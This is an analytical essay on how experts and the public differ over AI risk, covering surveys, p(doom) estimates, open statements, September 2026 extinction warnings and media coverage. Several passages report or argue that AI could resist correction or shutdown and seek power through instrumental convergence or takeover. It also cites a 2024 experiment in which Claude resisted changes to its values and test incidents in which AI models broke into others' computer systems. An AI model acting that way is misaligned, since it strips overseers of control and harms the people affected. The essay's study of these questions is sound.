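Three-quarters of the AI experts Pew surveyed expected AI to benefit them personally, and they have reason to, since its growth increases demand for their skills. People may easily generalise from their own prospects to the country's. Where experts work also seems to affect their views. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

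But superforecasters have no comparable career interest in AI, and experts in the German survey feared for their own careers only modestly less than the public did. Experts gave an average rating of −28.0 for the likelihood that AI would threaten their professional future, and the public gave −17.8. Self-interest may increase experts' optimism but is unlikely to be its only source.

Sex explains a small part of the gap. Men were more hopeful than women in both of Pew's groups. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that only about a quarter of the experts were women. If half had been women, with the same opinions, the figure would have been about 50%, and the 39-point gap would have shrunk by only about a sixth. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected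 a positive effect.

The effect of income is harder to test. People who present at AI conferences probably earn more than the average American, and money makes it easier to withstand job market changes. But adults in wealthy countries tend to be more fearful about AI than adults in poorer ones, so higher income does not always bring more optimism. A fair test would compare experts with non-experts of similar income and education.

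Experts and the public distrust institutions at similar rates, so distrust can explain little of the difference in how hopeful they are about AI. The public was nine percentage points more likely than experts to lack confidence in government and four points more likely to lack confidence in companies. Even if trust in government completely determined whether someone was hopeful about AI, it could account for only about nine points of the gap in hope. Trust may affect the groups differently, since an expert who distrusts an AI company may feel able to avoid its products, but both groups said they wanted more control.

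### Different ideas of what AI will do

The public also seems to expect fewer benefits from AI than experts do, and so has less reason to accept the risks. In the German survey, the likelihood that AI would help people with their tasks averaged +87.4 among experts and +39.4 among the public. For AI creating many jobs, the averages were +16.0 and −30.5.

Values could also play a part if the public gave more weight to risks. Petrova reports that experts' judgements depended about three times as strongly on benefits as on risks, while risks mattered more to the public. That result comes from comparing individual respondents. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner and colleagues also compared the 71 scenarios with one another, and found that the experts' ratings roughly followed this formula:

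value = −7.0 − (0.48 × risk) + (0.80 × benefit)

The public rated risk at 34.7 and benefit at −5.2 on average. With these ratings, the experts' formula gives a value of about −28, lower than the public's actual average of −19.7. The public's verdict would therefore have been more negative if they had weighed risks and benefits as experts do. On this analysis, the gap exists because the public sees more risk and less benefit in the scenarios than experts do.

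Whether the public expects faster or slower AI progress than experts varies between surveys. LEAP's public expected slower progress than its experts, but the German public was more likely than German experts to think that AI would surpass human intelligence within ten years. This may be because the surveys took place three years apart and in different countries. People may also readily agree with a general statement about intelligent machines, which they know from films, but be more cautious when asked to predict when a specific achievement will happen.

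The groups may also draw different policy conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compared 401 ordinary Americans with 69 economists, 38 forecasters with strong records and 52 specialists in AI companies or AI policy. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. But experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income, according to the working paper of the same name (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026). People who expect the same growth can still disagree about who should receive the gains, or how much protection workers should have if the forecasts are wrong.

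### Whether the gap concerns catastrophe

Most of these comparisons are about ordinary benefits and harms. Pew's headline question was about the effect on the United States, so the 56% of experts who gave a hopeful answer may include some who see a serious risk to humanity. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Similarly, the public's pessimism about jobs and human connection does not show that people expect extinction.

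The German survey asked both groups about the destruction of humanity. Both thought it unlikely, the experts more so. But a rating of −19.8 can't be converted into a probability, and its closeness to zero may partly reflect uncertainty. Only some of the 119 experts rated that statement. The survey's ten-year limit also excludes most of the period AI Impacts asked about, so an expert could have called extinction very unlikely in the German survey and still given it a 5% chance over a century.

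How researchers ask about extinction risk can even change which group gives the higher estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study, college graduates' median estimate was well above the superforecasters' when the graduates answered in percentages, but far below it when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events.

The evidence that experts and the public differ is somewhat stronger for loss of control, because the German public and experts were on opposite sides of the midpoint. But "can no longer be controlled by humans" could describe anything from a chatbot whose maker cannot stop people from copying it to a machine that has taken power, and respondents were not asked which they had in mind.

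## How does the expert debate reach the public?

Most people hear about expert opinion on AI through open statements, public resignations and the news coverage of both, and never see a survey of AI researchers. What they hear shows that some experts are worried, but not how many, and often not how worried they are.

### Open statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI figures signed it, as Geudens (2026) notes in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

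The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. Researchers with a p(doom) of 2% and 60% could both honestly sign it, since even a 2% chance of extinction may deserve to be a global priority. A newspaper could truthfully report that hundreds of experts had warned of extinction, but its readers would not learn whether the signers thought extinction likely.

The Future of Life Institute's more demanding statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people from outside AI, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Someone who fully agreed with the 2023 sentence could refuse to sign this one, for instance because they thought a ban couldn't be enforced.

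*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signers wrote that AI could help create a "dramatically better future", but they also saw "a real risk" that AI which automates AI research would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing such research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

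In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause". The signers count equally towards the total of 1,171, but their comments vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote only that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, its introduction should be intentional.

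That number is also a poor measure of the share of staff who agree. The companies employ many more people, and those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the statement.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, including roughly four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and said the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade.

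Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). That figure is probably a count of views, and one person can view a post several times. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that the post about what AI's builders believe had 24 million views two days later, far fewer than the post announcing the resignation. Many people therefore probably learned of the extinction warning from journalists and other users.

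Several colleagues and former colleagues publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, said concern among employees generally rose with seniority. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate.

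Their claims differed more than the coverage suggested.

| Speaker | Feared event | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | "Could" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills everyone | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Paul Christiano, former US government AI safety official | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Very near term | "Meaningful risk" |
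| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | AI goes badly for humanity in one of several ways | Not given | No figure for extinction |

Coxon's best-known claim was about the beliefs of people he had worked with for three years, so he was in a position to know. His experience is weaker evidence about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Hubinger's estimate addresses that question directly, but it comes from an AI safety researcher and would not look unusual beside the safety leaders' median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100.

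Marks's remark about seniority may be true of Anthropic, but it does not seem to hold across the field. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, seniority had little effect on researchers' estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that two days before Coxon's warning, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki was far more senior and wrote about the same danger, but the post contained no sentence as memorable as "could kill us all".

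### Objections from experts and officials

Some of the people who objected thought the danger was imaginary, while others objected for other reasons. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist whose p(doom) is effectively zero, said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon's account of what people at the two companies believe. But he doubted that their technical skill gave them much insight into the wider world, including how a war between people and machines would go. He argued that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted power, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to everyone's death. Marcus is not an AI booster, and he sees many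 real risks in the technology.

During tests in the summer, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits described the recent incidents as generally security failures, for which better security practices may be the more attainable remedy. But Dinaburg declined to predict the future and agreed that alignment looked much harder than his own work. He and Coxon could agree about every incident so far and disagree only about what the incidents imply for later systems.

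Officials objected mainly to slowing down. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" of fears about unemployment and the destruction of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. Someone can hold that view and still accept Hubinger's estimate.

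### How a range of estimates becomes two camps

A statistical mistake can make a range of opinion look like a contest between two sides. The news site Decrypt reported that only about 5% of researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey saw a high chance of extinction. The 5% was actually the median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, and 58% of them gave at least 5%.

The difference matters because the two descriptions fit different patterns of expert opinion. If every expert thought catastrophe had a 5% chance, there would be no camps. If 5% of experts were certain of catastrophe and the other 95% were certain it would not happen, there would be a tiny alarmed minority that a reader might reasonably ignore. Decrypt's wording suggested something like the second case, although the median estimate in that case would be 0%.

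Nobody can work out from the median what share of respondents thought the chance of an extremely bad outcome was high. Decrypt's figure might still be about right for some meaning of "high", since at most about 12% of respondents can have put that chance at 50% or more. Anyone who relied on the article, though, would have missed the large group who thought catastrophe unlikely but possible.

Choosing guests for a debate can have a similar effect without any factual error. In the AI Impacts survey, 42% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. Suppose that a television producer picked two respondents at random. The probability of getting one person from this group and one who thought disaster at least as likely as not would be at most:

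2 × 42% × 12% = about 10%

At least nine in ten such pairs would lack that contrast. A producer who wants a lively discussion will look for the contrast anyway, and viewers may assume that each guest speaks for half the profession.

Headlines in September 2026 also simplified who disagreed with whom. Constantin's article has one headline about a warning that "split Silicon Valley" and another about AI researchers backing the warning while the Pentagon rejects it. Readers of the first would expect a dispute among technologists, which also existed but was different from the dispute between researchers and the Pentagon.

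Other reports misstated what people had predicted. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) gives Christiano as an example, but the words it quotes are about loss of control, which people might survive. Zeteo ran a headline about nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon", but one of the nine, Wolfe, said he did not know his probability of literal extinction.

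Even a critic of the numbers misreported one of them. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's 10% estimate sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade", which means by 2036, but then describes the estimate as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. This error, which probably came from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", shortens the forecast period from ten years to little more than three.

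### Whom journalists quote

Research on news coverage suggests that a few experts have long received most of the attention. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) summarises a 2019 study of three decades of American and British media, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Women made up only 6% of the experts, and the study found that coverage favoured people from industry over academics. These findings predate ChatGPT, so they don't show who gets quoted now, but the events of September 2026 fit the pattern. Nearly all the people Zeteo listed worked, or had recently worked, at three companies.

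The small group of regular guests does not represent the field well. Hinton and LeCun are famous partly for disagreeing about extinction, and neither holds a view close to the median researcher's. Someone who gives catastrophe a 4% chance and worries more about misinformation is a less useful guest for a programme about human extinction.

Critics of the coverage also say that journalists seldom ask what a speaker is an expert in. Marcus complains that the media rarely separated what Coxon knew from his speculation. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball found "remarkably" little questioning of where the September estimates came from, because journalists assumed that the people who make AI must know best. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender's concern about how news coverage shapes who is seen as an expert. This criticism applies equally to LeCun's reassurances,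 since designing neural networks doesn't qualify someone to rule out a catastrophe any more than to predict one.

People also get their picture of AI from popular culture, which specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed for polarised views of the technology. The truck driver in the AP-NORC poll, for example, brought up *The Terminator*. Politicians also pass on expert opinion selectively. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, cited the admissions of "the very people building this technology" the day after Coxon's posts. Voters who hear the warning from Sanders and the dismissal from the Trump administration may respond partly to the speaker's party, which could help explain why Democrats and Republicans seemed further apart on AI in late September than in June.

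### Do warnings change people's minds?

Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

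*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this idea with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose their hypothesis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits.

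In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants remained much more concerned about the immediate risks whichever headlines they read. Evidently, people can worry more about one kind of risk without worrying less about the other. The result also weakens the idea that people must worry either about extinction or about bias and jobs.

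The experiments measured individuals' opinions, though, while newspapers have limited space and governments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction stories could still affect which risks institutions discuss, fund or regulate. A minister might be equally concerned about biased hiring software and rogue superintelligence but have time for only one bill.

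Longer texts can also change opinions, at least briefly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read about it. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little or no effect. But views shifted substantially among the 97 of 815 participants who read excerpts from three published articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

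This shows that the content of a warning matters more than whether it describes AI as thinking or deciding. The experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts, because participants answered the second set of questions right after reading. Hou and colleagues also paid participants and excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test. People who see a warning among other posts on their phones are unlikely to read it as carefully. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

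*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a more natural setting, an evening at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The evening consisted of a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among 89 attendees who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

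People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. Of them, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Experts have presumably heard the arguments before, so they have less reason to change their minds after an evening.

The audience chose to attend, and its starting estimate of 50% was already ten times the AI Impacts median, so the 20-point rise is weak evidence of how the wider public would react. There was also no comparison group that attended a different event. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, or by two or three people. Almost everyone had agreed before the estimate rose, so the extra alarm hardly affected what they wanted done.

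Concern about AI may also fail to produce action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns about existential risk have not led to sustained public mobilisation, and that people worry more about AI when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they have an interest in finding an effective message, but no obvious interest in which message it is. Their conclusion fits The Argument's poll, in which few of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue.

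This evidence doesn't show that the public follows the balance of expert opinion. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines and Hou and colleagues used alarming articles, so participants could have reacted to a frightening message without learning how many experts agree with it. Experimenters could test this better by showing one group the full distribution of AI researchers' estimates, another a debate between LeCun and Hinton, and a third nothing, then asking all three groups what they believe and what they think experts believe.

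### Opinion before and after September 2026

Researchers can measure the effect of the September warnings on the public only if a pollster asked similar samples the same question, in the same way, shortly before 8 September and again afterwards.

Comparing different pollsters is a poor substitute. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September 64% of AP-NORC's thought it was developing too fast. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while only about 1% of AP-NORC's did not choose one of the three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was about 75% in February and 65% in September. Coxon's warning is very unlikely to have reassured that many people, so the difference probably comes from the polls themselves.

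Even if people were asked exactly the same question before and after the warnings, it would be hard to isolate the warnings' effect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the week before Coxon resigned, and on the day he resigned it announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Someone who became more worried that week might have been reacting to these advances rather than to the warnings.

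### Warnings as marketing, reassurance as business

Some sceptics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, which gave them a reason to impress investors. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) suggests in *Will AI Kill Us All?* that rich companies may also want to frighten governments into imposing rules that they can afford to follow but new competitors cannot.

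These theories explain the behaviour of companies better than that of the individuals who spoke out. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before he would have owned his Anthropic shares, and so gained nothing from a higher valuation. Alex Turner, another supporter of the warning, had already left Google DeepMind. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Forgoing shares, as Coxon did, is stronger evidence of sincerity than a promise to give them up, although resigning can also bring fame. The people who resign are likely to be the most worried, so their sincerity does not show that their colleagues feel the same.

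Marcus makes a different claim, that talk of doom has enriched AI companies whatever the speakers intended, because investors "toss in billions more" each time they hear it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investment by showing what AI could do, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. Warnings and investment would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Investors may well have taken some warnings as evidence of powerful technology, but that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the products.

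The companies' lobbying complicates both the view that their warnings are sincere and the view that they are a ploy to keep out rivals through regulation. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against their public messages, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company would have less reason to fight audits if it believed its product might kill everyone. It would also have less reason if it wanted regulation to keep out rivals, unless it wanted only rules that it had designed. It is also possible that a company's researchers are sincerely afraid while its lobbyists protect its business.

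People who play down the risk can have just as much to gain. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who dismisses the extinction warning, sells the chips companies use to train AI, and a pause would reduce sales. LeCun runs a new AI company, AMI Labs. Michael leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster and helped conduct its failed negotiations with Anthropic over limits on military use. Most of the prominent people on both sides have a commercial or institutional interest, so that alone is not a good reason to dismiss a view.

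A speaker's commercial interest in AI is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not share that interest. The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides some, because researchers could not raise a company's share price by answering a questionnaire. More than a thousand of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, which is hard to explain as marketing. The typical answer was only 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who understands AI is secretly terrified.

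## What do the experts disagree about?

Experts on AI catastrophe disagree mostly about how quickly AI will advance once it can do AI research, whether very capable systems will have goals that harm people, and whether people could stop such systems. They disagree less about whether anyone will build powerful AI this century. Moderate differences on each question multiply into very large differences in p(doom).

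### From near zero to 99%

Published estimates of p(doom) vary widely, from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists other well-known people's estimates, taken from the website of the campaign group PauseAI.

| Person | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, computer scientist | Below 0.01% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–20% |
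| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 70% |
| Dan Hendrycks, AI safety researcher | Above 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | Above 95% |

The list is not a sample of expert opinion, and these people did not all estimate the same thing. Hinton's figure here is 50%, but in September 2026 he called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

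### How moderate differences multiply

Splitting p(doom) into steps can show where two people disagree. The steps are that someone builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, the AI is misaligned, people fail to stop it, and the result is an existential catastrophe rather than a disaster people recover from. Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, gives the probability of catastrophe by this route.

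Here are two invented people, one worried and one sceptical.

| Step | Worried | Sceptical | Worried ÷ sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds powerful AI | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| It is misaligned | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| People fail to stop it | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| All four | 16% | 0.24% | 67 |

Neither person is certain about any step, and both think powerful AI is more likely than not, but their final estimates differ by a factor of 67. Resolving one disagreement would not close the gap. If the sceptic agreed that misalignment was 50% likely, their p(doom) would rise from 0.24% to 1.2%, still far below the other person's 16%.

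Growiec and Prettner use different steps. In their model, AI capable of doing all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), takes over the important decisions (p₂), and is misaligned from the start (p₃). If it is aligned at first, it may still become dangerous later because it will not let people correct its goals (p₄). That gives two routes to catastrophe:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

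Someone who gives every step a 50% probability has a p(doom) of about 19%. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive but gives a takeover only a 30% chance, with p₃ at 30% and p₄ at 50%, gets about 20%. A third person who thinks a takeover is 80% likely but expects the AI to be well aligned and correctable, with only a 10% chance of failure on each count, gets 15%. These three people would seem to agree if a newspaper listed their estimates in a table, but the second should care most about preventing a takeover, while the third is relying almost entirely on alignment.

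Any such calculation also depends on which probabilities a person multiplies. Sceptics often argue that extinction requires many things to go wrong, so its probability must be small. Worried experts answer that survival requires many things to go right. If survival needed five separate precautions to work, and each had an 80% chance, all five would work only 33% of the time. Both calculations are arithmetically valid, but the sceptics' fits a world in which people can notice a failure and repair it, while the other fits a world in which one failure is enough to ruin everything.

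### The case for high risk

Developers train an AI model by rewarding behaviour that looks good rather than by writing its goals directly, and they cannot fully check what it has learned to pursue. Growiec and Prettner give several reasons to expect trouble if such a system becomes far more capable than people.

A highly intelligent system would not necessarily have good aims, since it could be very good at pursuing almost any goal. People also find it hard to state what they want, and tend to use imperfect substitutes such as economic output. A powerful system that maximised the substitute might badly damage whatever the substitute left out.

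Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of winning at chess can both do more if they have more computers and nobody switches them off. So an AI might resist control without hating people. If it succeeded, its makers would have no chance to learn from the mistake and try again.

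A takeover could also happen without a rebellion, if people gradually handed over control, each for a sensible reason, and then found that they could not take it back. Companies that let AI make decisions may outcompete those that wait for human approval, and armies face the same pressure.

Paul Christiano, a former US government AI safety official, thinks the danger is close. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He puts the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also worries that AI companies' security is so weak that someone might steal a dangerous system even if the company that built it decided not to release it.

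This case is weakest where it moves from a tendency to seek power to a catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner apply instrumental convergence to AI with open-ended goals. A system whose only goal is to finish today's assignment has much less to gain from seizing power, and nobody knows which kind of goal future training will produce. There is some evidence that models can resist changes to their values, including a 2024 experiment with Anthropic's Claude that Growiec and Prettner cite. But resisting in an experiment takes far less ability than defeating everyone who wants to switch the system off.

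### The case for low risk

The best-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can control and that will take time to spread through the economy. They reject treating it as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They still think AI is important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

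This view lowers the estimate at several steps. If AI spreads slowly, people have time to find faults while the stakes are still limited. If people continue to direct AI systems, a misaligned one is a defective product rather than a rival power.

Narayanan has since applied the argument to AI research. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does, he warns against assuming that automating tasks will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one at increasing speed. He says that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. People do the work between the tasks, such as deciding what to build and judging whether a result makes sense, and this work is hard to specify well enough to hand over to AI. Narayanan expects the same in research,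 and thinks this human bottleneck also helps people stay in control.

Sceptical forecasters add reasons to doubt the last step. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report a 2023 study in which eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, argued that killing every human would be extremely difficult, even for an AI that killed a great many. The sceptics also saw no convincing reason why an AI would want to, and gave little weight to theories without real-life examples.

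The difficulty of killing everyone is a good argument against extinction, but a weaker one against existential catastrophe, because people could survive and still lose power permanently. Narayanan's argument has a different limit, which he acknowledges in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He defends the "normal technology" view "unless and until" there is a break with past progress, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one. If people no longer took part in that research, the bottleneck he relies on would be gone.

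### Tools or agents

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two sets of beliefs. Experts who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

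The table gives the average answer in each professional group, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement in Field's survey | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
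| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

AGI here meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The groups nearly agreed that advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they disagreed much more about whether people could turn it off. Many academics and engineers therefore seem to expect this drive but doubt that it would be hard to control. Safety researchers were also more confident that today's methods are enough to reach AGI, which raises their estimate at the first step.

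An expert who holds one of Field's "tool" beliefs is more likely to hold another, but the experts did not divide into two camps matching his two sets of beliefs. Their average answers to most of these statements were close to the midpoint of 3. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was at most 1.3. It would have been about 2 if half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed.

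Experts who knew less about AI safety were somewhat less worried. 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

Some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, as Field suggests, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in knowledge statistically explain only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry may also lead people to read more about safety. And the sample included about ten well-informed, very concerned safety researchers, who could account for some of the correlation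 by themselves.

Field also asked participants to read a short passage. Some read Stuart Russell's argument about alignment, some read other warnings, and others read a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the warnings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings might have had a larger effect, although people can't learn much from a few minutes of reading.

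Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which he did the survey, so the results are more useful for showing which beliefs go together than how common they are.

### Will AI speed up its own development?

Much of the disagreement about speed concerns recursive self-improvement. The main opponent of the "normal technology" view is the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI advances very rapidly after it automates AI research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls recursive self-improvement the biggest disagreement between the two sides. The group expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems for which today's limitations no longer matter.

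In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason was that it would accelerate every other danger, leaving less time to respond.

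Sixteen of the 25 also expressed doubts about explosive growth, for example because of limited computing power. At least 11 of the 20 who considered a runaway process among the worst risks must therefore also have had doubts about whether it would happen.

The main split was between AI companies and universities. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to automated AI research. Academics more often thought automating AI research would take a conceptual breakthrough, perhaps in creativity or in judging which ideas are worth pursuing. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work. One doctoral student said an academic who raises it risks being taken for a "crackpot".

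Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports three explanations from interviewees: people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, company researchers have watched their own systems exceed expectations, and the companies need to impress investors. The second is a reason to trust company researchers more than academics, while the other two are reasons for caution. The interviews cannot show how much each contributes.

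The interviews also can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on closely related subjects, and interviewed only seven current company researchers and nine academics. But the interviews do show that the words "doomer" and "booster" combine two separate questions, whether AI will improve itself far beyond human ability and whether that would go well. Among the interviewees who believed AI would improve itself that far, some expected this to go well and others expected people to lose control.

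By late 2026 the debate had moved to shorter timescales. On 27 November, Patel (2026) hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20%.

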